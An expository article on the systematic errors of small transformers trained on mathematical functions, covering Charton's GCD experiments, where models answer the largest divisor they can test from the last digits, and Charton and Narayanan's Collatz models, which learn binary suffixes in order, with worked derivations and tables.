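# Structured errors in small transformers trained on mathematical tasks

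## Small transformers, exact tasks and kinds of wrong answer

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in one sequence of symbols and produces another. The largest language models are transformers with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, trained on text of all kinds. Researchers also train far smaller transformers, with around 20 million parameters, on examples of a single mathematical function, such as the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers or the eigenvalues of a matrix. The mistakes these small models make often follow a pattern. For example, a model trained on GCDs may return the same smaller common divisor for every pair with a given GCD. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained models on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into (3n + 1)/2, and found that when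 the models were wrong, they had mostly applied the right operations the wrong number of times.

Accuracy measures only how often a model fails. The wrong answers are evidence about the computation that produced them, provided one can distinguish a pattern from a coincidence. To do that, it helps to know how numbers are encoded as input and how the model's output is decoded into an answer.

### Arithmetic as translation

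Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, framed the calculation of a GCD as a translation task, like translating French into English. The source sentence is a pair of integers and the target sentence is their GCD, both written as tokens, the indivisible symbols on which the model operates. Charton wrote each integer as its digits in a chosen base B, one digit per token, with a plus sign in front that also separates the two numbers. In base 10, the pair (8, 12) becomes the five tokens + 8 + 1 2, and the correct translation is + 4.

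The choice of base changes what the model receives. Here is the number 160 in three bases, without its sign:

| Base | 160 as tokens | Digit symbols in the vocabulary | Tokens for a number just below 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 6 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 24 | 6 16 | 24 | 9 |

In base 24, the last token of 160 is a single symbol for 16, since 160 = 6 × 24 + 16. Larger bases give shorter sequences but need a larger vocabulary. The base also determines which properties of a number are easy to read. In base 10, the last digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 2, 160 ends in five zeros, which shows that it is divisible by 32.

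The models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in Charton and Narayanan's models, and revises these vectors over four layers. Each layer uses attention, which mixes information from the other positions into each vector, so the vector for the last digit of one operand can depend on the last digit of the other. The decoder, which has a single layer in their models, then generates the answer from left to right. At each step, it combines the tokens already generated with the encoder's vectors and assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. A special token marks the end of the answer.

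Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an input x with the correct output tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and leave aside the sign and the end marker. A decoder that gives 1 a probability of 0.9, and then gives 5 a probability of 0.5, incurs a loss of about 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. Had it given the 5 a probability of only 0.01, the last term alone would have been 4.6.

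This formula does not measure the distance between two numbers. If half of the probability at the last position goes to a wrong digit, the penalty is the same whether that digit is 6 or 9. Being numerically close to the answer reduces the penalty only through the individual tokens that the model gets right.

A trained model outputs probabilities, which a decoding method turns into an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position, appends it to the output and repeats until the end marker comes up. The same input always yields the same output, so a wrong answer cannot come from random sampling. But greedy decoding also hides the less probable answers. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the inputs in a group, and the correct answer is 5 for 80% of them and 15 for the rest. The model minimizes its loss on this group by giving the first token 5 a probability of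 0.8 and the first token 1 a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding then always outputs 5, even though the model gives 15 a probability of 0.2.

The usual score for such models is exact-match accuracy, the share of test inputs for which every output token is correct. This measure is harsh because it counts a nearly correct output as a complete failure. In one example from Charton and Narayanan, the correct output in base 24 was 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1 and the model produced 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 8, 8, 2, 20, 1. Eight of the ten tokens agree, and the two numbers differ by about one part in nine million.

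### Why these tasks suit the study of errors

Every GCD problem has one indisputable answer, which Euclid's algorithm computes in microseconds. A researcher can therefore grade 100,000 predictions without human annotators and compute how each wrong prediction relates to the right answer, such as their ratio, their difference, and the digits and divisors they share. Charton and Narayanan contrast this with the annotated datasets common elsewhere in machine learning, where label quality varies and failures are almost impossible to analyse because predictions are only marked right or wrong.

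A short program can also generate any number of problems of any chosen kind, which matters most for rare cases. The probability that two random integers have GCD k is 6/(π²k²), so 100,000 random pairs would include about 270 with GCD 15 but only seven or eight with GCD 90, too few to establish a pattern. Charton therefore built a second test set with around 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, by drawing pairs with no common divisor above 1 and multiplying both members by k.

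We could learn nothing about arithmetic from a model that had memorised its training examples, and with text from the internet it is hard to rule out that a test question appeared in training. Memorisation is easier to rule out here because there are so many possible problems. Charton drew both operands from the integers up to a million, which allows 10^12 pairs. Charton and Narayanan drew odd integers up to 10^12, of which there are 5 × 10^11, and trained each model on about 300 million examples, or 0.06% of the total. A random test set of 100,000 numbers should therefore include about 60 that the model had already seen, too few to affect the results. The models' correct answers on the rest, and their consistent errors, come from some form of generalisation.

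The experiments also need little compute. Charton and Narayanan report that each of theirs ran within a few hours on one machine with an outdated graphics processor. This let them train 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, and check whether a pattern of errors came from the mathematics or only from how the numbers were written.

### Four wrong answers to one question

The greatest common divisor of 30 and 45 is 15. Suppose four models working in base 10 get it wrong, answering 5, 16, 51 and 83.

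The answer 5 does divide both numbers. Both end in a digit, 0 or 5, that marks them as multiples of 5, whereas nothing in the last digit marks them as multiples of 3. A model that can test for 5 and cannot test for 3 would give exactly this answer. Charton's base-10 model behaved in this way, returning 5 for practically every test pair whose GCD was 15, and his base-2 model returned 1 for the same pairs. (Nine in ten of the operands in training were above 100,000, so a pair as small as (30, 45) hardly ever occurred there, and the reply to this very question might differ.)

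But a model would also answer 5 if it dropped the first digit of 15 or copied the last digit of 45. The pair (24, 36), whose GCD is 12, separates these explanations. A model that recognises only divisors that are products of 2s and 5s should answer 4, one that drops the first digit should answer 2, and one that copies the last digit of the second number should answer 6.

The natural reading of 16 as the GCD of 30 and 45 is a near miss, since it is only one more than the correct answer, 15. That would be an odd error for a GCD, because 16 divides neither 30 nor 45, and a model that had learned anything about divisibility ought to avoid it. The model may instead have been uncertain about the second digit, since the tokens 1 6 and 1 5 share their first member, in which case 19 would have been as likely. A less obvious possibility is that 16 is a valid answer attached to the wrong kind of input,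 since it was among the GCDs that Charton's base-10 model could predict correctly. To choose between these explanations, one could check whether the same model's other errors cluster around the correct values, share a leading digit with them, or repeat a short list of numbers.

The answer 51 has the digits of the correct GCD, 15, in reverse order. Perhaps the model computes the GCD correctly and then outputs its digits in the wrong order. If it always reverses them, which is easy to check, pairs with GCD 12 should produce 21, pairs with GCD 25 should produce 52, and pairs whose GCD is a single digit, 11, or 22 should come out correct. If none of this happens, the 51 was an accident.

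The remaining answer, 83, is a prime that shares no digit with 15, divides neither operand and is far from the right size, which suggests that the output is unrelated to the problem. A reader can still find a formula for it, such as 83 = 128 − 45, but a formula for a single answer is easy to devise after the fact and doesn't show how the model produced that answer.

The same objection applies to the more appealing explanations. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random would answer (30, 45) with a smaller common divisor (1, 3 or 5) three times in a hundred, with a neighbour of the correct answer, 15, twice, and with its reversal, 51, once. About six guesses in a hundred would therefore look like structured errors. Only testing an explanation on repeated examples removes this doubt. If the model is guessing at random, a rule that predicts a single number for each input has a one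 in a hundred chance of matching the model's answer on one input, and a 10^−40 chance of matching on twenty fresh inputs in a row.

Cognitive scientists adopted a similar standard of proof when they studied schoolchildren. According to VanLehn's summary in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, Brown and Burton (1978) found that children doing multicolumn subtraction had a surprisingly large variety of "bugs", small misconceptions that lead to systematic errors. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger will compute 42 − 18 as 36. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a child only if it generated the child's answers to an entire test, including the digits of the wrong ones.

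### Structured errors and hallucinations

A structured error is a wrong output that a stated rule predicts from the input. The rule must predict the specific output, such as 4 for the pair (24, 36), not just that the model will get the pair wrong. The rule need not be sensible. If a model answers 1 to every input, the rule "always answer 1" predicts all its mistakes, so they are structured even though they reflect no arithmetic.

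A random hallucination is a wrong output unrelated to the correct answer, as 83 appears to be. "Random" describes this lack of relation, not chance in the decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that answers 83 will do so every time it receives the same input. Some errors fit neither definition. In the base-24 example above, the wrong number is clearly related to the right one, but closeness alone does not predict the digits 8 and 8 in the middle.

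Many authors use "hallucination" much more broadly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply it to any plausible falsehood that a language model produces. In one of their examples, which is close to arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, when the correct count is 1. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, similarly defines them as output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the given context. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, go further and include any inaccurate modelling of the world that a user can observe. Under all of these definitions, the wrong answer 5 to gcd(30, 45) can count as a hallucination, even if a consistent rule produced it.

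Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose reserving it for wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. That definition works for a chatbot, which can reply that it does not know, but a small transformer whose vocabulary consists of digits, signs and an end marker cannot express doubt, so all of its errors would count as hallucinations.

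Charton and Narayanan use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean an irrelevant prediction. They find that such random hallucinations almost never happen in their Collatz models, which is compatible with the models giving thousands of wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues could call hallucinations.

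## Greatest common divisors: one answer for each class of inputs

Charton released the GCD experiments in August 2023 and revised them in March 2024. The transformers have four layers and, in base 10, about 34 million parameters. They trained on pairs of integers drawn uniformly between 1 and a million, with 300,000 new pairs in each epoch. After each epoch, Charton tested the model on two sets of 100,000 pairs. In the natural set, which is distributed like the training data, 61% of the pairs have GCD 1 and 15% have GCD 2. In the stratified set, every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally common. Charton measured accuracy on the natural set and used the stratified set to count how many GCDs up to 100 the model predicts correctly. The base-10 model reached 84.7% accuracy but predicted only 13 GCDs correctly.

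### Three rules

Charton found that three rules account for nearly all the answers of these models, right and wrong:

1. The model gives one answer, f(k), to almost all pairs (99.9%) whose GCD is k.
2. The correct answers are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For every other k, f(k) is the largest correctly predicted GCD that divides k.

If D is the list of GCDs that a model predicts correctly, the third rule reads

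f(k) = the largest d in D that divides k.

For the base-10 model, the members of D up to 100 are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100, which are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. The largest member that divides 15 is 5, so the model answers 5 for every pair with GCD 15. The only member that divides 7 is 1, so it answers 1 for every pair with GCD 7. The model had not learned 32, the next power of 2, and answered 16 for pairs with GCD 32.

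The same GCD produces different errors in different bases:

| True GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 48 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 1 | 48 |

The first rule follows from the third, so it adds no further evidence. If a model's answer depends only on the 2s and 5s shared by the two operands, it is the same for all pairs with a given GCD, whether or not the model represents the GCD itself. Charton takes the first rule to mean that a model can tell whether two pairs have the same GCD. This is too strong, because the base-10 model answers 1 to pairs with GCD 1, 3, 7 or 9, so its output doesn't distinguish these pairs.

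### What the last digits reveal

The members of D are the divisors that a model can test using only a number's last digits. Any number n can be written as q·B^m + r, where r is the number formed by the last m digits of n in base B. If f divides B^m, then f divides n exactly when it divides r. In base 10, the test needs two digits for 4 and 25, three for 8, and four for 16.

The GCD of 123465 and 678930 is 15, but the largest common divisor that their last digits show is 5. The final 5 and 0 show that 5 divides both numbers. The first number is odd, which rules out 2, and neither 65 nor 30 is a multiple of 25, which rules out 25. For 123473 and 678937, whose GCD is 7, the final 3 and 7 rule out 2 and 5, which leaves 1. The last digits don't show whether a number is divisible by 3 or 7, because neither 3 nor 7 divides a power of 10. For example, a third of the numbers that end in 65 are multiples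 of 3, the same share as for any other ending.

If this account is right, performance should depend almost entirely on the prime factors of the base, and it does. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the model predicted 38 GCDs correctly and reached 96.8% accuracy. In base 11 it predicted two correctly, 1 and 11. In base 997, a prime too large to be a GCD in the stratified set, it got only GCD 1 right. Model size hardly mattered. In base 30, Charton obtained 93.3% accuracy from a one-layer model with 300,000 parameters and 93.4% from a 24-layer model with 714 million, and in base 31 every size gave about 61%. LSTMs and GRUs, older networks that read their input one token at a time, produced similar counts, including 38 correct GCDs in base 420. So the errors are not caused by a shortage of parameters or by anything specific to transformers.

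Charton reports that in practice the models learn only the divisibility tests that need the last two digits. The results for the larger bases fit this. The square of 210 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, and the base-210 model learned 4 but not 8. Likewise, the square of 420 is divisible by 16 but not by 32, and the base-420 model learned 16 but not 32. The limit is looser in small bases, where the base-10 model learned 16, which takes four digits, and the base-2 model learned 64, which takes six.

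### Small primes learned late

Models learn the members of D in sudden batches. A base-30 model began with 17 correct GCDs, which were products of one number from {1, 2, 4}, one from {1, 3, 9} and one from {1, 5}. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50, then 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660. Each batch consisted of a new prime power and its products with divisors the model had already learned.

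With large bases, some models eventually learned primes that do not divide the base. One base-1000 model correctly predicted 13 GCDs after 84 epochs, all of them products of 2s and 5s, and then its training loss stayed flat for about a hundred epochs. At epoch 188 it was correct on 0.2% of pairs with GCD 3, and five epochs later it was correct on 93%, after seeing only about 100,000 more such pairs. By epoch 220 it predicted 22 GCDs. Charton relates this to "grokking", in which models first memorise their training examples and begin to generalise only much later. The two are similar only in the sudden jump after a long stagnation, because these models never saw the same examples often enough to memorise them.

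When the model learned 3, its errors changed as the third rule predicts. It now answered correctly for pairs with GCD 15, and it answered 3 instead of 1 for GCDs 33 and 39, 6 for 42, and 15 for 45. This is stronger evidence for the rule than its fit to the first set of answers, since Charton could not have adjusted it to fit the new errors. The rule also holds for much better models. When half or more of the training operands were small numbers, a base-2401 model predicted 73 GCDs correctly, and for the other 27 it still answered with the GCD's largest divisor on its list. It answered 1 for the 16 primes from 29 to 97, 2 for 58, 3 for 87, 7 for 49, 27 for 81 and 14 for 98. The exceptions occur while a model is learning a new divisor. For a few epochs, for example, its answers to pairs with GCD 49 are split between 7 and 49.

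The number of GCDs a model learns depends on how often its training examples repeat, as well as on the base. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained base-1000 models on about a billion examples each. Models that saw each example only once ended with 27 correct GCDs on average, while models that saw the same 25 million examples 42 times each ended with 62. A model that misses a divisor may therefore be able to learn it with different training.

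### High accuracy from a short list

The 13 correct GCDs of the base-10 model include the most common ones. Adding up 6/(π²k²) over all products of 2s and 5s gives

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …) = 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24 = 0.844.

A model that follows the three rules in base 10 should therefore answer 84.4% of random pairs correctly, and the best of Charton's six runs scored 84.7%. (An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical value of 88.6%, but its formula for bases with more than one prime factor is not this sum. For base 15, the appendix gives 80.3%, the sum gives 71.2%, and the model scored 71.7%.)

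A training log in *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for a software package built for such experiments, shows the same pattern after one epoch in base 1000. The model answered 8,323 of 10,000 random pairs correctly, all with GCD 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 or 40. It missed only seven pairs with these GCDs, but it missed all 1,670 pairs with other GCDs. The base-997 model is a more extreme case, with 61.3% accuracy from a single correct GCD. Charton and Kempe prefer to count the GCD values a model gets right, because accuracy makes such models look much better than they are.

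### Why a class gets its most common answer

The last digits explain why the base-10 model cannot separate GCD 5 from GCD 15, but not why it answers 5 to both instead of answering 15 to both or alternating between them. Charton observes that the model's answer is the smallest and most common GCD in the group, but does not derive this from the training method, although the derivation is short.

Consider a class of inputs that the model treats alike. It must then output the same probabilities for all of them. Let p_k be the share of the class whose GCD is k, and let q_k be the probability that the model gives to the answer k. The average cross-entropy loss on the class is

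−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k).

The model does not affect the first term on the right. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q_k = p_k for every k. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the answers within the class, and greedy decoding then returns the most common answer.

One class consists of the pairs whose GCD shares no factor with 10 (1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on). A random pair is in this class when neither 2 nor 5 divides both numbers, which has probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/25) = 0.72. The GCD is 1 with probability 0.608, so the answer 1 is correct for 0.608/0.72 = 84% of the class. GCD 3 is the next most common, at 9%. The class that contains 5, 15, 35 and 45 has the same proportions, because multiplying every GCD by 5 divides each probability by 25 and leaves the ratios unchanged. The answer 5 is therefore correct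 for 84% of that class, and GCD 15 makes up 9%.

The argument also covers bases other than 10 and models at any stage of training. A number d divides both members of a random pair with probability 1/d², and it is their GCD with probability 6/(π²d²), so 61% of the pairs that d divides have GCD d. A class whose smallest GCD is d contains every pair with GCD d and only pairs that d divides, so at least 61% of its pairs have GCD d. Greedy decoding outputs any answer with more than half of the total probability, because each of that answer's tokens has a conditional probability above one half. The third rule follows if the model can recognise the divisors in D and no others. The derivation also assumes that training brings the model's probabilities close to the best possible ones, but nobody has published these models' probabilities to check this.

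A natural explanation for the flat stretches in the training loss here too is that once a model has matched the frequencies of the answers in each class, its loss cannot fall until it learns to split a class. Learning to test whether a prime p divides both inputs can lower the average loss by at most the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability 1/p². This bound is 0.35 for 3, 0.10 for 7 and 0.05 for 11, which would help explain why models mostly learn small primes first. But a model in base 2023 learned 3 about a hundred epochs before 2, even though a test for 2 could have lowered the loss more, so the difficulty of the test in a given base must matter as well.

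### The same rule for other functions

A model that learns nothing about its inputs puts them all in one class. Charton and Kempe produced this case with multiplication modulo 67, in which the model must give the remainder when the product of two integers is divided by 67. The remainders from 1 to 66 each occur about 1.5% of the time, and 0 occurs about 3% of the time. Models that failed to learn the task answered 0 to every question because it was the most common remainder, and they scored about 3%.

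Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, provides an independent test. An integer is squarefree if no square above 1 divides it, so 30 is squarefree but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. Lowry-Duda trained small transformers to decide whether an integer is squarefree from its remainders modulo the first 100 primes alone. These remainders do not directly show whether 4 or 9 divides the integer. The models reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree". To find out how the models beat that baseline, Lowry-Duda trained one on only the remainders modulo 2 and 3, and it still scored 70.1%.

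The explanation is again that the models give the most common answer in each class. Squarefree numbers make up 81% of odd numbers and 41% of even numbers, so answering "squarefree" to odd numbers and "not squarefree" to even ones is correct about 70% of the time. Lowry-Duda proves these percentages and compares the models' behaviour with the GCD results, where the last digits play the role of the remainders. He adds that discussions with other mathematicians often led to algorithms for computing the function, which was misleading because the models were predicting its value from correlations.

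A later experiment qualifies the first rule, because inputs with the same correct answer fell into at least two classes. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained models to raise one integer to the power of another and give the remainder on division by a third. At a checkpoint with 30% accuracy, their model answered 19 to all 10,012 test questions whose correct answer was 91, but only 512 of those questions were distinct. When they removed the duplicates and generated more questions, the most common answer became 1. The model still gave 19 for common inputs but 1 for rare ones, and Africa and colleagues suggest that 1 serves as a fallback for unfamiliar input.

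Duplicates cannot explain Charton's result. Even for GCD 100, the stratified test set draws its thousand or so pairs from about 60 million possibilities, so hardly any will repeat. The exponentiation experiment instead shows that classes depend on what the model can distinguish. The model may distinguish inputs by how familiar they are, so the classes need not follow the mathematical structure of the problem.

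### When all the answers are equally common

If the model answers 1 because 1 is the most common GCD in its class, changing how often each GCD appears in training should change the answer. The classes should stay the same, because they depend on the digits. Charton trained base-10 models on pairs whose GCDs were uniformly distributed from 1 to 100. Of these GCDs, 40 share no factor with 10, and each makes up 2.5% of that class, so none is the most common.

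Charton published the model's most frequent answers at successive epochs, of which these are a part:

| True GCD | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 1 | 19 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 14, 18 | 2 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 4, 12 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5, 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

The classes are the same as before, and at each epoch nearly every pair in a class gets the same answer. An exception is epoch 267, when the pairs in the first row were split almost evenly between 11 and 19. The answer changes from one epoch to the next but remains a member of the class, since no other answer is ever correct there. Because 40 answers score almost equally, a slight change in the parameters is enough to change which one scores highest.

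Accuracy on the natural test set consequently fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. Most of the drop came from the first row of the table, because 61% of random pairs have GCD 1 and the model stopped answering 1. Over the same three epochs, the number of correct GCDs was 14, 14 and 15, although about half of them changed each time. Each class contributes one correct GCD, whichever one the model predicts, so the count follows the number of classes. The model could still distinguish exactly what it had before, even though the accuracy alone suggests a sudden loss of ability.

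The answers are also less random than a 40-way tie suggests, for a reason that Charton does not discuss. Greedy decoding chooses the first digit before the second. In the class of 5, the eight possible GCDs are 5, 15, 35, 45, 55, 65, 85 and 95. Two of them begin with 5, and each of the other six begins with a different digit. The first token should therefore be 5, which has a probability of 25%, against 12.5% for each of the other six digits. The model then faces a tie between stopping at 5 and adding another 5. At all seven epochs in the published table, the answer was 5 or 55, which random choice from the class would produce only a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, the class of 4 should yield 4 or 44, the class of 8 should yield 8 or 88, and answers in the class of 2 should begin with 2 or 6. Answers in the largest class should begin with 1, 3, 7 or 9, because each of these digits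 begins five of the 40 GCDs, while the other digits each begin four. All 35 answers in the table for GCDs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 fit these predictions.

A less drastic change to the training data leaves the rules intact. The models' answers stop being predictable only when the most common answer is no longer more common than the others. Charton also trained models on examples in which each GCD k, up to 100, appears with probability proportional to 1/k. Among the GCDs that share no factor with 10, the proportion equal to 1 then falls from 84% to 40%, but 1 is still three times as common as 3. Charton reports that the three rules still hold when this distribution is combined with more small operands.

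Lowry-Duda found a similar tie. The Möbius function of an integer is 0 if the integer is not squarefree, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. The two nonzero values are almost equally common, and the models never learned to tell them apart. At epochs with similar overall accuracy, the models split their answers between +1 and −1 very differently.

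### Eighteen answers for one class

In base 1000, a model trained on uniformly distributed GCDs eventually broke the first rule as well. Until about epoch 200, it behaved like its base-10 counterpart. It had 14 classes and gave the same answer for every input in a class, though that answer changed during training. It then learned to recognise multiples of 11, followed by multiples of 3 by epoch 260 and of 7 by epoch 400, by which time it predicted 41 GCDs correctly. It learned 11 before 3, although 3 divides more of the GCDs. As the classes became smaller, the model began to give different answers to inputs in the same class.

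At epoch 400, the model gave 18 different answers for pairs with GCD 1, all of them primes between 11 and 97 and therefore wrong. The most frequent, 41 and 83, were each given for 13% of these pairs. For pairs with GCD 2, the model gave ten different answers, which were 2 and nine numbers from 22 to 86, each twice a prime.

Under greedy decoding, a model that assigned the same probabilities to every pair in a class would give them all the same answer. This class received 18 different answers, so the probabilities must have varied from pair to pair. When about twenty answers are almost equally probable, even a tiny variation can change which one is chosen, and that variation may have nothing to do with the GCD. The model may instead have begun to detect larger primes and been partly right. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether, for example, pairs with GCD 17 received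 the answer 17 more often than pairs with GCD 1 did, but Charton's breakdown covers only GCDs 1 to 5.

No stated rule predicts which of the 18 answers a given pair will receive, so these errors do not meet the definition of a structured error. They are not random hallucinations either, because for a pair with GCD 2 the model still reliably returned an even number not divisible by 3, 5 or 7. The unpredictable phase did not stop the model from learning. From epoch 400 it began to identify individual GCDs, starting with the largest, and by epoch 740 it predicted 95 of the first 100 GCDs correctly. It did worst on GCD 1, the most common case among random pairs, which it got right 43% of the time.

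## The long Collatz step and the inputs that models learn

A model that predicts GCDs chooses from a short list of answers, so it can score well by recognising a class of inputs and giving all of them the same answer. This does not work for Charton and Narayanan's Collatz function, which has about 253 billion different answers for 500 billion possible inputs, according to *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, the slides of a talk by Charton. So a model that has recognised a class of inputs must still calculate the answer for each one.

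### Two loops

The Collatz rule halves even numbers and replaces an odd n with (3n + 1)/2. Starting from 27, it produces 41, 62, 31, 47 and so on. According to the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, every starting number eventually reaches 1. The experiments don't depend on whether this is true.

A long Collatz step goes from one odd number to a later one by way of two loops:

1. Start with an odd n and apply n → (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The number of these up-steps is k, and the even number at the end is the apex.
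2. Halve the apex until the result is odd. The number of halvings is k', and the final odd number is κ(n).

For 27, the up-steps give 41 and 62, and one halving gives 31. So k = 2, k' = 1 and κ(27) = 31.

There is a formula for κ(n) because an up-step has a simple effect on n + 1:

(3n + 1)/2 + 1 = (3/2)(n + 1).

Each up-step multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, so the apex is (3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1. Dividing by 2 another k' times gives

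κ(n) = ((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k'.

For fixed k and k', computing the long Collatz step is ordinary arithmetic. The formula reduces to (3n + 1)/4 for k = k' = 1, and to (9n + 5)/8 for k = 2 and k' = 1. But the loop lengths k and k' depend on n, so a model has to choose the right formula as well as apply it.

For example, n = 149 is 10010101 in binary. One up-step gives (3 × 149 + 1)/2 = 224, which is even, so k = 1 and the apex is 224. Since 224 = 32 × 7, five halvings follow, and κ(149) = 7.

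### How the last bits determine the loop lengths

The first loop length is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. If n ends in exactly k ones, then n + 1 ends in exactly k zeros and equals 2^k·m for some odd m. Each up-step replaces one factor of 2 in n + 1 with a factor of 3. After k up-steps, no factor of 2 remains, and the number reached is 3^k·m − 1, which is even.

The second loop length also depends only on the last bits, which is less obvious. For k = 1, the proof compares n with a number a whose bits alternate, such as 10101 or 1010101, and which has more bits than n. These numbers satisfy 3a + 1 = 2^r, where r is one more than the number of bits in a. For example, 3 × 21 + 1 = 64. Therefore

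3n + 1 = 3(n − a) + 2^r.

Suppose n and a agree in exactly their last q bits. Then 2^q is the largest power of 2 that divides n − a. Neither multiplying by 3 nor adding the higher power 2^r changes this, so 2^q is also the largest power of 2 that divides 3n + 1. The apex is half of 3n + 1, so k' = q − 1.

For 149 we can take a = 341, which is 101010101 in binary. The two numbers differ by 192 = 64 × 3, so they agree in their last six bits and k' = 5, as found above. In general, k = k' = 1 if n ends in 001, k' = 2 if it ends in 1101, and k' = 3 if it ends in 00101.

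Charton and Narayanan prove that every k has a similar reference sequence, S_k. It ends in k ones, and to their left a block H_k of 2 × 3^(k−1) bits repeats without end. The first three blocks are

H₁ = 10, H₂ = 111000, H₃ = 111101101000010010.

If n ends in exactly k ones and agrees with S_k in exactly the last s bits, then k' = s − k. One of Charton's examples is the ending 001101000010010111, for which k = 3 and k' = 14. The smallest number with this ending, 53,399, rises to 180,224 in three up-steps and then falls to 11 in fourteen halvings. In the slides of another talk, *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton relates the theorem to a 2006 result by Kontorovich and Sinai.

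The theorem also shows how common each pair of loop lengths is. To identify a pair (k, k') takes the k + k' bits that agree with S_k and the next one, which does not. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, and in a random odd number each of the other k + k' bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Hence

P(k, k') = 2^−(k+k').

### Fifty-six models, one staircase

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on random odd integers n up to 10^12 and their κ(n), both written as digits in the model's base. In base 24, for instance, 149 is written as 6 5 and κ(149) as 7. The models received no information about loops or binary suffixes.

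Exact-match accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. Seven bases, all divisible by 8 or 12, reached about 99.5% or more. The odd bases did worse, and the best of them, base 33, reached 89%. Their scores clustered, with eleven of the 28 between 70% and 72% and another eight between 55% and 57%.

The bunching occurs because accuracy rises in jumps of several percentage points during training and stays flat between them. Models in different bases pass through the same levels, some faster than others, and a model's final score is usually the level it had reached when training stopped. The paper gives two sets of scores for the odd bases, and where these disagree, they often differ by whole levels. For example, the two scores for base 7 are 70.2% and 36.9%.

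To find out what changes at a jump, Charton and Narayanan grouped the test inputs by their remainder on division by a power of 2, or equivalently by their binary suffix. The base-11 model was correct on 99.9% of inputs with remainder 1 on division by 16, 99.9% of those with remainder 9, and 96.6% of those with remainder 11. Its accuracy was below 1% on every other class of odd inputs. Inputs with remainder 1 or 9 are those ending in 001 in binary, and inputs with remainder 11 are those ending in 1011, so the model had learned the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1).

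Every model learned the suffixes in the same order. The accuracy levels follow from the probabilities above:

| Suffixes learned | Loop lengths (k, k') | Share of inputs added | Total accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 1/4 | 25% | base 3, 24.8% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 1/8 | 37.5% | base 11, 37.3% |
| 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1/8 + 1/16 | 56.25% | base 19, 55.9% |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/32 | 71.875% | base 27, 71.4% |

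(The paper prints 71.825% for the last level, but the fractions add up to 71.875%.)

Unlike in the GCD experiments, the classes are the same in every base, and the base determines only how many of them a model learns.

### One bit at a time

Charton and Narayanan say that models learn in order of increasing k + k'. The table fits this only roughly, because models learn (3, 1), whose sum is 4, at the same time as (1, 2) and before (1, 3) and (2, 2). In their discussion, they also give a more exact account, in which a model learns the binary suffix of its inputs one bit at a time.

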